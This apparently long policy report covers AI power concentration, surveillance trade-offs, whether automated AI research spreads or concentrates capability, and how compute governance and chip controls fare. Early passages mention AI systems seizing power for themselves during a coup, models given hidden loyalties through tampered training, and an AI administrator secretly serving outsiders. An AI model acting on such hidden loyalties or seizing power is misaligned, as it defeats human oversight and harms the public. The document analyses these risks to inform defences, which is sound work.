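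Davidson and colleagues doubt that it would. Someone attempting a coup would have to trust AI systems to seize power for him, and he couldn't easily use people to supervise them because most people would oppose his plan. His attempt could therefore help the AI systems take power for themselves. Davidson has also argued that rule by one person might be even worse than rule by AI. Still, he and his colleagues accept that some measures against coups could make an AI takeover more likely, so each measure should be examined separately.

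Another reader feared that leaders would respond to the threat by putting their own allies in charge of AI companies, which would make a coup easier. Davidson and colleagues hope that leaders will agree on protections while nobody knows who would win. Yet another reader pointed out that a hacker could alter a model's training and get the same result as a disloyal insider, which is a good reason to protect models from outsiders as well as from their own developers.

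The proposed defences include audits for hidden loyalties, openness about what the best systems can do, and security that stops insiders from tampering with training. Fisher would also give legislatures and courts their own AI systems so they could keep up with an automated executive. He wants safeguards strong enough to survive the election of a would-be tyrant. But these measures require someone to inspect AI companies, and people who fear surveillance worry about how far the inspections would go.

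### Watching every computer

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described an extreme measure that a society might take to prevent mass catastrophes if technology let ordinary people cause them. Everyone would have to wear a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI would analyse the recordings as they came in, and officers would investigate anything suspicious.

The reasoning behind this kind of surveillance is hard to dismiss, though few people would want to live under it. If one builder could kill millions, catching 99% of dangerous builders would not be enough. Builders would also become harder to find as training became cheaper, so inspectors might begin with a few data centres but would eventually have to search offices and homes.

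The Intelligence Curse gives another example of how far controls could extend: the campaign group PauseAI has proposed a global authority that would decide when anyone could train a model with more than a billion parameters (weights). That would cover some models smaller than GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

The essays predict that governments will get such powers after a disaster and then keep them, citing the economic historian Robert Higgs, who argued that governments don't fully give up the powers they gain in a crisis. Officials could also use a system for finding dangerous models to learn which journalists were using AI to investigate them.

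According to the hosts of Wisdom of Crowds, Jack Clark asked in a conversation they recorded how far to turn the "dial" from personal freedom towards collective control once one person can do what only a whole country could do before.

It makes more sense to set the balance between freedom and safety separately for each activity, according to how much harm it could do and what officials would need to see. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, takes away very little freedom and could prevent a catastrophe. Reading everyone's conversations with AI would take away a lot and might still miss the one person who ran a model at home.

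### Limits on inspection

**Inspection that reveals compliance but not content** would have an AI system examine confidential records and report only breaches. Researchers are developing this method for agreements between states, and The Intelligence Curse suggests using AI auditors this way within countries too. A regulator could publish the inspection program so that anyone could see what it checks, and secure hardware could sign the result to prove that the builder ran that program.

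Relying on the program weakens security because it finds only what someone designed it to find. In the Hugging Face incident, different people at OpenAI had seen different signs of trouble but hadn't connected them, and a program that answered one narrow question might have missed the connection too. A dishonest builder could also read the published program to learn what to avoid, or withhold the incriminating records.

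False alarms are another problem. Suppose a million builders use the program, 100 of them are dangerous, and it classifies each builder correctly 99% of the time. It will flag 99 dangerous builders and about 10,000 harmless ones. Because fewer than one in a hundred flagged builders would be dangerous, a flag could justify investigating a builder further but not punishing them.

Officials would need a warrant to read someone's prompts, code or training data. To get one, they would have to show a judge specific evidence against that person, who could later challenge the search. Getting a warrant takes time, and a swarm of agents can do a lot of damage within hours.

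A compromise would let officials freeze a suspicious computing job immediately but require them to convince a judge within, say, three days that the freeze was justified. If they were wrong, they would have to compensate the owner. Some attackers would still take the freeze as a warning and delete evidence or start a copy elsewhere. Judges would also have to rule quickly. The Intelligence Curse warns that if AI speeds up the executive while courts and legislatures stay slow, the executive could end up making all the decisions.

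**Expiry dates** would make it harder for governments to keep emergency powers after the emergency. A power to search private computers might last two years unless legislators voted to renew it. But a patient attacker could wait for it to lapse, and a deadlocked legislature could let it lapse by accident. Governments could reduce this risk by applying short expiry dates only to the most intrusive powers. A less intrusive rule, such as requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders, could be permanent.

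**Duties that rise with capability** would not affect most people, just as capital requirements and audits could apply only to riskier products. Someone running a small writing model would have no duties, while a company whose model could help design a pathogen would have to accept outside inspection and protect the model's weights from theft.

The risk is that a model moves up a level without anyone noticing. A builder could hide what the model can do, or fine-tune it to be more dangerous after it passes the tests. Regulators could test popular open-weight models and warn people when a new version requires more care, but they would miss unpublished versions.

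### Private use and wider ownership

A right to run models privately would let people use and modify AI on their own machines without telling anyone. This matters for self-government as well as privacy. For example, an opposition party could analyse leaked documents without showing them to a company that depends on government contracts.

The right means little to people who can't afford the equipment. The Intelligence Curse expresses the hope that every home will eventually have a chip capable of running powerful models. Until then, it suggests "confidential computing", in which people rent a machine whose owner can't see what they run on it. It also warns that an AI system costing $20,000 a year might be cheap enough for a company to replace a worker with, but too expensive for the worker to use herself.

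Private use is probably the safeguard that weakens security the most, because no provider can notice misuse or cut it off. If ten million people ran capable models privately and one in a million of them wanted to commit mass murder, ten potential murderers would have such a model. The right to private use should therefore exclude models with severely dangerous skills, and governments should control the other things an attacker needs, such as pathogen DNA. Ball's limit on anonymous access to large amounts of computing power would also help, because confidential computing could otherwise hide a large training run.

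Wider ownership of AI capital would protect people's incomes if their labour lost its value. The Intelligence Curse proposes a public fund that owns shares in highly automated companies and pays citizens a fixed percentage. A fund as large per person as Norway's would give each citizen about $12,000 a year if it paid out 4% annually. Carvalho expects elites to have no incentive to support a basic income once they no longer depend on workers, which is a good reason to start the fund early.

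People with an income can still lose influence, though. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. The government could also threaten to stop the payments, so personal accounts that it couldn't seize without a court order would be safer.

Shares don't give anyone access to a model's weights, so they pose little direct risk to security. The indirect risk could be larger, because a government would find it harder to stop a dangerous but profitable project if every voter's income depended on AI profits. At a minimum, the officials who manage the fund should not also supervise safety.

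### Associations that make their own rules

People could also govern some uses of AI themselves. *Self-governing systems* (2025), a paper from Imperial College London and Stanford, studies groups of people and AI systems that make, enforce and change their own rules without an outside authority.

One of its examples is a shared office where an AI system manages the energy. The system tries to turn off the lights and heating to save power, while the workers want to see and stay warm. They need an agreed way to settle the conflict, and a way to change the rules if it keeps happening.

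The paper lists eight features that such a group needs to last. It needs terms for joining, procedures for routine work, a process for changing its rules, and ways to reach decisions and act on them together. It also needs trustworthy people to keep its knowledge reliable, monitoring with a right of appeal, limits on what the group can decide, and a settled form of government that determines how it deals with outside authorities. Members must understand what they are agreeing to, get something in return, and be able to leave. As long as AI systems aren't persons, human values take priority over theirs. According to the paper, automatic termination for breaking a rule would not affect an AI system the way it would affect a person.

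The same principles could work for AI builders. Suppose 200 small companies formed an association that shared computers, hired an auditor and expelled members that skipped safety tests. They would have more bargaining power with the large developers, and each could help write the rules it had to follow. A government could check the association's work instead of inspecting every member.

The freedom to leave is also a security problem, because a reckless company could quit as soon as the rules became inconvenient. And members might agree on rules that protect one another but not the public. The law would therefore still have to set minimum standards for dangerous systems and require any company that left to find another overseer.

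An association can also lose its own freedom. *Self-governing systems* discusses the "iron law of oligarchy", the tendency of even democratic organisations to fall under the control of a few people who run them for their own benefit. An AI administrator could make this worse if it secretly served someone outside the group. Members would need the power and enough technical knowledge to inspect and replace it.

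## Does automation spread AI development or concentrate it?

Of the proposals so far, registers, insurers and builders' associations matter most if thousands of companies can build capable AI, while protections against coups matter most if one or two developers pull far ahead. Automated AI development could lead to either outcome, because it makes a given capability cheaper for everyone but also gives the richest developers more resources.

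### Cheaper for everyone, better for the rich

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses a simple model to separate two effects. In the model, the price of hardware determines how much compute a developer's budget buys, and the quality of the algorithms determines how much performance that compute produces. As hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. This is the access effect. The performance effect is that the same budget also buys a better model than before, so the biggest spenders move ahead too.

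Suppose a capability costs $1 billion to train today and the cost falls tenfold every year. After five years, a hobbyist can train it for $10,000. But a developer that still spends $1 billion will then get 100,000 times as much for its money as it does today, so its lead over the hobbyist will be proportionally the same.

So predictions of spread and of concentration can both be right. The access effect matters most for the kind of misuse Toner worries about, and the gap matters most for the risk that one company will overpower the rest.

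The gap between richer and poorer developers can close if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a richer developer can barely improve on them. In other fields, a small advantage is worth a lot. For example, a trading firm whose model is slightly faster than its rivals' can take most of the profit.

The basic model assumes that developers' budgets stay constant, that they all know the same methods, and that they train their own models. In practice, the leaders have raised their budgets much faster than anyone else. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. The leaders have also become more secretive. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but published almost none of this for GPT-4. Both changes widen the gap between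 the leaders and other developers. Open weights and paid access narrow it, because they let people use models they could not have trained themselves.

Pilz and colleagues mention automated research only in a footnote. They write that if AI became good enough at research, the leaders could deploy more and better automated workers, which would make their compute even more efficient. Three years later, much of the dispute is about whether this claim is right.

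### How fast costs are falling

Researchers agree that developers need less compute each year to reach the same capability, but they disagree on how much less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of the yearly reduction from Ho and colleagues (2024), Gundlach and colleagues (2025), Whitfill and colleagues (2025) and Ho (2026). The last column of the table below extends each estimate at a constant rate.

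| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly improvement | Time until 1% of the compute is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Main training run, small scale | 1.5 times | 11 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Main training run, frontier scale | 2.5 times | 5 years |
| Ho and colleagues | Main training run | 3 times | 4 years |
| Whitfill and colleagues | All software improvements | 3.5 times | 3.7 years |
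| Ho | All software improvements | 10 times | 2 years |

Part of the disagreement comes from what people count, since improvements after the main training run are harder to measure. Developers have also published little about how much compute they have used since 2024, so outsiders can't say exactly how much of a new model's ability comes from better methods. The difference between two years and eleven matters a great deal to anyone planning controls on compute.

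Cheaper hardware speeds this up a little. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, which means it grows about 1.4-fold a year. Together with a threefold yearly gain from algorithms, that would cut the cost of training about fourfold a year.

The price of running a model has fallen faster. Chan and colleagues cite research by Cottier and colleagues which found that the price of a given level of performance has dropped between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Some of that drop also comes from cheaper hardware. At those rates, work that cost $1,000 last year would now cost between about $1 and $111. This helps small builders a lot if they use AI to improve existing models, but it doesn't make a large training run affordable.

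Most of them will start from open-weight models, so how far these lag behind the best closed models matters more to them than the cost of training. Edwards and Emberson estimated this lag at four months in May 2026. Some estimates of China's lag behind the United States are longer, but they compare countries rather than open and closed models.

The true lag may be longer than four months, because a frontier developer may have a better model in-house than the one it sells. A short lag also doesn't mean that small builders can train such models themselves, because they get them from a few companies that have large clusters and give the models away. If those companies stopped, everyone who depends on them would fall behind quickly.

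### What newcomers gain

Automation could remove the newcomers' other big disadvantage, their inability to hire enough experts. Chan and colleagues estimate that an automated research staff could be equivalent to 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. They divide the around 10 trillion tokens OpenAI can generate a day by the about 500,000 tokens AI models used, in one set of tests, on a research task that lasted up to a working day. The estimate assumes AI that matches human experts and costs no more to run than today's models.

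By the same arithmetic, a company with a thousandth of OpenAI's compute would have 20,000 automated researchers. This would be a huge change for a start-up, since even frontier developers employ only thousands of human researchers, but OpenAI would still have a thousand times as many automated ones.

The start-up might also have to wait to benefit from automation. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, warns that the first fully automated researchers may need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million of them would then do the work of a few thousand people, and the company with a thousandth of the compute would have the equivalent of a few researchers. In that case automation would help the leaders first, and small builders only after it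 became much cheaper.

Open tools already let small teams automate parts of AI development. Chan and colleagues describe a pipeline that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. This is a modest success, since workshops can be less strict than the main conference. But once such software is published, it is as easy to copy as any other.

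New firms such as Recursive Superintelligence, Mirendil and Noeri are also entering the field. Their existence is weak evidence of spread, because founding a company is much easier than training a competitive model. If one of them got close to the frontier with a small fraction of the leaders' compute, that would be much stronger evidence.

Something like that may have happened before. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* examines how the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 model within months while using less compute for training. One possible explanation is that a follower can skip much of the search for methods that work. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released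 model. A rival that learned which experiments had worked could, in principle, do only the final run.

Followers don't seem to save that much, though. Denain and Wu estimate that Chinese companies divide their compute in roughly the same way. This suggests that even companies behind the frontier have to run many of their own experiments, perhaps because the leaders' published results leave out important details.

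### What the leaders keep

Leaders have more chips, and their advantage has been growing. The compute used to train notable models has increased four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Hardware also gets cheaper, so a builder with a fixed budget can buy about 1.4 times as much compute each year as the year before. At these rates, the builder's compute as a fraction of the leader's shrinks by roughly two thirds every year.

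The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, gives a rough idea of how far behind this leaves the small builder. Cunningham and colleagues find that tenfold more training compute is associated with about 15 more points, or around a year's progress at the recent pace. By that measure, a builder with a constant budget falls seven or eight points further behind every year, even if it knows all the leader's methods.

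It may do worse than that, because many of the best methods work better at large scale. If the estimates by Gundlach and colleagues are right, four years of progress make training about 39 times as efficient at the frontier but only five times as efficient for small models. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version as a formula:

capability = compute × (algorithmic efficiency or compute, whichever is smaller)

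Suppose a small developer has 10 units of compute, a large one has 100, and automated research raises algorithmic efficiency to 1,000 for both. The small developer reaches a capability of 100 and the large one 10,000. Neither has enough compute to make full use of the algorithms, but the large one gets far more out of them.

This might be partly a historical accident, because developers kept getting bigger clusters and looked for methods that worked well on them. Thousands of small builders with automated researchers would have good reason to look for methods that suit small clusters, but nobody knows how much they would find.

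Compute growth could also slow. Cunningham and colleagues mention shortages of power and capital, and local opposition, which stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If the leaders could no longer expand so quickly, their advantage in chips would stop growing and followers would have time to catch up.

A leading developer can also keep its best models to itself. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from frontier developers, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Their questions included whether companies would release models that could speed up AI research.

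According to the paper's summary, 17 of the 25 people expected companies or governments increasingly to reserve such models for internal use. In the detailed results, 20 people gave a clear answer. Half of them expected companies to keep the models internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or on government action.

The most common reason for withholding the model, raised in 12 interviews, was that releasing it would help competitors. Limited compute came up in ten interviews, since a chip that serves customers can't do research at the same time. One participant suggested that $100,000 of compute might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries. The danger of spreading the capability came up in six interviews, including the risk that rivals would distil the model.

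The main argument on the other side was also financial. A start-up founder told the interviewers that developers have to raise another $20 billion every year and need growing revenue to persuade investors. Others expected the government to step in, or thought customers in specialist fields would find uses for the models that the developers never could. Three interviewees thought the knowledge would spread anyway, through departing staff, spies or independent discovery.

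Developers can respond to both pressures by selling a weaker version of their best model. One participant expected them to train a large model, use it to produce cheaper ones for customers, and never release the original. A small builder would then have a useful model, but the leading developer would have a better one for research.

Only 25 of the 182 people invited to the study took part, the sample wasn't random, and an AI system sorted the answers into categories. The study also predates most of the automation that Anthropic and OpenAI have since reported. But events have moved in the direction most participants expected. OpenAI never meant to release the main model in the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic has limited access to its Mythos models, though for safety reasons and not to hold back competitors.

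### The software feedback loop

In the strongest version of the concentration argument, a developer automates its research, the automated researchers make the software more efficient, and the developer can then run more of them on the same chips. If this speeds up enough, a small head start could become a very large one, even without new chips.

Whether it does depends on the balance in Chan and colleagues' equation, between extra research labour and ideas that get harder to find. Forethought illustrates this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. What happens next depends on how many more papers the following doublings need:

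| | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers at work | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Papers needed if each doubling takes 3 times as many | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Time taken | 2 months | 3 months | 4.5 months |
| Papers needed if each doubling takes 1.5 times as many | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Time taken | 2 months | 1.5 months | 1.1 months |

If the work triples each time, progress slows down. If the work grows by only half each time, progress speeds up, and the formula reaches infinity after eight months. Real progress would run into physical limits before then, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

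Forethought also uses the letter r for this balance, but defines it as the number of times software efficiency doubles whenever the total research effort so far doubles. Better capabilities count too, if they add as much to the AI's output as a doubling of efficiency would. Each doubling takes longer or shorter than the last by a factor of:

2^(1/r) ÷ 2

The numerator is the growth in the work needed, and the denominator, 2, is the growth in the workforce. If r is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the work, so progress accelerates even with the same number of chips. For example, each doubling takes 63% as long as the one before if r is 3, and 35% longer if r is 0.7.

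Whether a head start fades or becomes permanent depends partly on r. Suppose two developers have the same chips, their first doubling takes a month, and one automates its research four months before the other. With an r of 0.7, the leader is about three doublings ahead when the follower starts. Six months later the lead has shrunk to little more than one doubling, because the leader has slowed down more. With an r of 3, the leader's doublings become almost instantaneous in less than three months, so it would have reached whatever limit exists before the follower began.

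The estimates fall on both sides of 1. Forethought cites research by Epoch AI that gives central values of 1.4 for image recognition, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need, 1.1 for linear programming (a common method for planning problems) and 3.5 for a type of logic puzzle. The range for image recognition alone is 0.8 to 2.4. The three research areas used in Chan and colleagues' calculation have central values between 1.2 and 1.9.

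Forethought's best guess for r is 1 to 4 under past conditions, but it lowers this to between 0.5 and 2 if the number of chips stays fixed. Past researchers had more compute every year, so they could make the easiest discoveries at each new scale. A developer with a fixed number of chips would run out of easy discoveries sooner. But most estimates of r leave out improvements made after the main training run, and including them would raise the estimates.

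Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the data and assumptions behind the debate are less reliable than most people realise. That seems right, because researchers who estimate r usually have to count something like the number of people who publish papers, which is a poor measure of how much useful work those people did.

### Could a shortage of chips stop it?

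Researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to run. If experiments are essential, a million more AI researchers may just wait in a longer queue. Economists often describe this with a formula in which two inputs can partly replace each other:

research speed = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The more negative ρ is, the harder it is to replace one input with the other. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a value of −0.2, at which an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers would make progress at most about 30 times faster. With the equal weights used here, the limit would be 32 times at −0.2, four times at −0.5 and twice at −1. There is no good estimate of the right value. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily labour can replace compute in AI research, but Cunningham and colleagues describe their attempt as inconclusive.

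Forethought thinks developers could get around much of the problem. Better software reduces the compute that experiments need, and automated researchers could design experiments more carefully, stop bad ones early and use small ones to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its compute. Chan and colleagues are less sure, because small experiments may be a poor guide to what works at much larger scales.

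A shortage of chips is a good reason to doubt an extreme intelligence explosion, but it gives little reason to expect AI development to spread. If chips limit everyone's research, the companies that own the most chips will do the most research. Newcomers would benefit more if good ideas could replace experiments, although the leaders could then accelerate further too.

### How strong the loop is now

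Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI progress is already feeding itself. They ask when AI's own contribution would be enough to speed up progress without any growth in chips or human staff, which they call a "self-sustaining acceleration". Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return on research × research gained per index point × index points gained from better algorithms > 1

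The return on research plays the same role as r, and they estimate it at about 1. The last quantity is about 6.5, based on the relationship between compute and the capabilities index. The middle quantity therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, which means that a model scoring one point higher would have to make the company's research at least roughly 15% more productive.

To see how close Anthropic was, they compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. They assumed that the older model gave its users no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. That is a compounded gain of about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4.

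So the loop wasn't strong enough to sustain itself, even on an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues consider too high. Reaching 15% a point would have taken a gain of a little over ninefold over the 16 points. The twelvefold gain that some Anthropic employees reported to METR in October doesn't necessarily reach 15% a point, because they were using a newer and more capable model, so their gain is spread over more than 16 points.

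The 9% is also an average over a period in which the effect was growing. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had increased 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists describe the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain part of the loop, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

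Any acceleration might be temporary. Suppose training has two steps that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that step's compute to zero, training would become only twice as efficient, and further progress would depend on improving the other step. A developer could gain a lead during such a spurt and lose it when the spurt ended.

The acceleration might also be narrow. AI could become extremely good at tasks with quick, clear results, such as speeding up code, while improving slowly at judgement or work in the physical world. The leader would then pull ahead in AI research and mathematics, but its model might be little more useful to a hospital or a factory than a free one.

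Another, slower loop doesn't need automated research. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips, which are used to produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues regard it as self-evident that this is already happening inside AI companies. The loop favours whoever has the most customers, so AI development could become more concentrated even if r is well below 1.

### What happens to a four-month lag

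People usually give the lag between leaders and followers in months, but developers could come to make much more progress in a month than they do now. The figures below are an illustration, not a forecast. They assume that the frontier now rises by 15 index points a year and that followers are four months behind.

| Speed of the frontier | Points a year | Gap if the lag stays at four months | Lag that would keep the gap at 5 points |
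|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 15 | 5 points | 4 months |
| Three times faster | 45 | 15 points | 41 days |
| Ten times faster | 150 | 50 points | 12 days |

A 5-point gap is small enough that a follower could close it with about twice as much compute, based on the relationship between compute and the index. A 50-point gap is more than three years of progress at today's speed, and closing it would take over 2,000 times as much compute. The followers in the last row would be as many months behind as they are today, but they would be using a different class of model from the leader's.

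Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* concludes that full automation could easily make AI progress more than three times faster, averaged over a year, and might make it more than ten times faster. Forethought doesn't expect a 30-fold speed-up without a major change in how AI works, and warns readers not to trust the exact numbers.

Followers might catch up in 12 days by distilling the leader's model or by applying a newly published method to a model they already had. They couldn't do it by repeating the leader's training run, which can take three months or more at present. If the leader kept its model internal and its methods secret, followers would have to make the same discoveries themselves.

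Followers would also be faster than today, because they would have their own automated researchers. If automation sped up everyone's research equally, a four-month lag would shrink to 12 days and the gap would stay at 5 points. The gap grows only to the extent that the leader speeds up more than the followers. The leader probably would, given its advantages in chips, private models and revenue, but the gap would reach the full 50 points only if followers couldn't shorten their lag at all.

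Meanwhile, the access effect would continue. In the ten-times case, a follower that stays four months behind also improves by 150 points a year once the acceleration reaches it. It would soon have models far beyond today's, so a growing gap wouldn't make followers less dangerous.

### What would settle the dispute

A few companies hold much of the missing evidence. Cunningham and colleagues ask these companies to publish how quickly their algorithms are improving, what share of technical advances AI produces, and a breakdown of research spending, which Chan and colleagues also want. There is no public data on how much the companies spend on running models for research.

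Experiments could show whether chips or researchers are the main constraint on progress. A company could randomly assign extra staff to some teams and extra compute to others, then compare their progress. This would be expensive, but AI systems could take the place of human researchers in the experiment. A cheaper method is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone helped nearly as much as doubling both, the software loop would be a serious possibility. If it hardly helped, chips would be the main constraint.

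Researchers should also measure efficiency at several scales. If automated research improves small models as quickly as large ones, newcomers will benefit much more than the estimates by Gundlach and colleagues suggest. An outside team could test this directly by giving automated researchers a fixed, modest budget every few months and recording how close their models come to the frontier.

The most useful measure would be the gap in capability between the best model inside any company and the best model that anyone can download. If the gap stays near 5 points while frontier models improve faster, the capability is spreading about as fast as it grows. If the lag in months stays the same but the gap in points keeps growing, the leading companies are extending their lead. Measuring the gap would require someone independent, such as an embedded evaluator, to test the models that companies haven't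 released.

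## Can AI builders still be found and stopped?

Most plans to restrict AI builders assume that a government can find them, usually by tracking the computing power they use. This works fairly well for large training runs but much less well for people who modify or run existing models, and that group will probably grow the fastest.

### Why governments follow the chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons for governing AI through computing power. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much power and cooling. Whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them. Officials can count the chips and measure their performance. Very few companies can make them. At the time, only the Dutch company ASML made the machines that print the most advanced chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC made most of the chips, and Nvidia designed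 more than 90% of the graphics chips used in data centres.

Chips are easier to control than the other inputs to AI. Anyone can copy published data and algorithms, but two people can't use a chip's full capacity at the same time. Skilled researchers are scarce too, but a free country can't track people the way it tracks machines.

Recent measurements mostly support the case for governing AI through compute. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* had used satellite and permit data to cover 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. A government with intelligence agencies and legal powers should be able to find more.

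However, finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its chips are doing. Ansari (2026) observes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that EU and US rules have relied on developers to report their own training compute, and that neither jurisdiction has set up an independent technical way to check the figures.

### Capability that a compute threshold misses

A model can be more capable than its training compute suggests, even when that figure is accurate, because developers can improve the model after its main training run by fine-tuning it, writing better prompts or giving it tools. Forethought cites an analysis in which one such improvement often raised performance in a particular field as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and occasionally as much as a roughly 100-fold increase. With a fivefold gain, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, less than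 a third of Illinois's threshold, could perform in that field like one trained with 1.5 × 10^26.

A model can also do more if its user runs it with more compute, for example by letting it reason longer or by running more copies. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. That capacity also depends on memory and the connections between chips, so a regulator who counted only operations per second would have missed much of the growth.

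Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model builds on a training run that another company paid for. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that it is extremely difficult to detect which computers are running copies of a model, because each copy needs relatively little compute. The paper treats this as a reason to regulate development, before the copies exist. This is a good argument for monitoring future large training runs, but such monitoring doesn't help with a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

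Automated research would make the problem worse. Forethought warns that rapid software progress could make compute-based measures outdated for the leading developers, and that governments would need to monitor research inside the companies instead. Embedded evaluators could do this at a few frontier developers, but not at thousands of small ones.

### Training across many sites

Developers can also spread a training run over several places. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between a company that coordinates its own distant data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, and a community that pools its computers without a central coordinator. Regulators can still hold the company responsible for its model, but the community may have nobody whom they can order to stop.

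Community projects are still small. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) finds that the largest used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier training runs. At the speeds Epoch AI gives for the largest active network and for a frontier data centre, these are the times each would take to reach the legal thresholds:

| | EU threshold (10^25 operations) | Illinois threshold (10^26 operations) |
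|---|---|---|
| Largest community network | 4 months | 3.5 years |
| Frontier data centre | 9 hours | 4 days |

The compute used in these projects has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold at the frontier. If both trends continued, the projects would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen this decade because the projects would struggle to gather enough chips. They also become less efficient as they grow, and a run with 10,000 participants might need about six times as much compute as a centralised run to get the same result.

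But they could escape the current rules long before they reached the frontier. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had enough computing power to perform 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, twice the EU threshold. Fine-tuning is even easier to split across machines. In one project, more than 800 machines helped improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model.

If developers split training across many data centres, inspectors would have to watch smaller sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares a single cluster of 100,000 chips with 20 data centres that have 5,000 each. It warns that even small advances in distributed training could make "very invasive monitoring" necessary.

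### Rented and smuggled chips

China is the best test of whether a government can control who uses chips, because the United States has been trying to limit China's supply since 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the amount from each source, measured as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same processing power.

| Source | Central estimate | 90% range |
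|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

By these estimates, smuggled chips and chips abroad provide just over half of the total. The figure for remote use is the least certain. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served Chinese companies, and none would say.

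Much of this renting was lawful as of May 2026, when Carnegie Endowment (2026) described a $1.2 billion deal that gave the Chinese company Tencent access to 15,000 advanced Nvidia chips in Japan. Carnegie Endowment also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have been using chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because of delays in communicating over long distances, but the Carnegie report suggests that they can.

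Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts smuggling higher, at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s in total through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected, though the report's central assumption is about a quarter.

Other evidence suggests the trade is large. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 Chinese online listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. It warns that the data is patchy. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

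Epoch AI's central estimate of the compute that got past the controls is only about 3% of the world's AI compute, so the controls haven't collapsed. But that is about as much as xAI, a frontier developer, had at the time. Controls that leak only slightly can let through enough chips for another serious competitor, if a buyer can bring them together.

### Hanson's argument

Stopping the smuggling wouldn't address the economist Robin Hanson's argument, made on his blog Overcoming Bias in September 2026, that regulation of this kind has to keep expanding. He estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen roughly tenfold a year over the past four years, with a range of threefold to thirtyfold. Rules that apply to a fixed level of capability must therefore cover more and more companies, countries and other organisations.

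Suppose ten actors can afford a system today, and the number who can afford it rises in inverse proportion to its cost:

| Years from now | Cost falls threefold a year | Cost falls tenfold a year | Cost falls thirtyfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 30 | 100 | 300 |
| 2 | 90 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| 3 | 270 | 10,000 | 270,000 |

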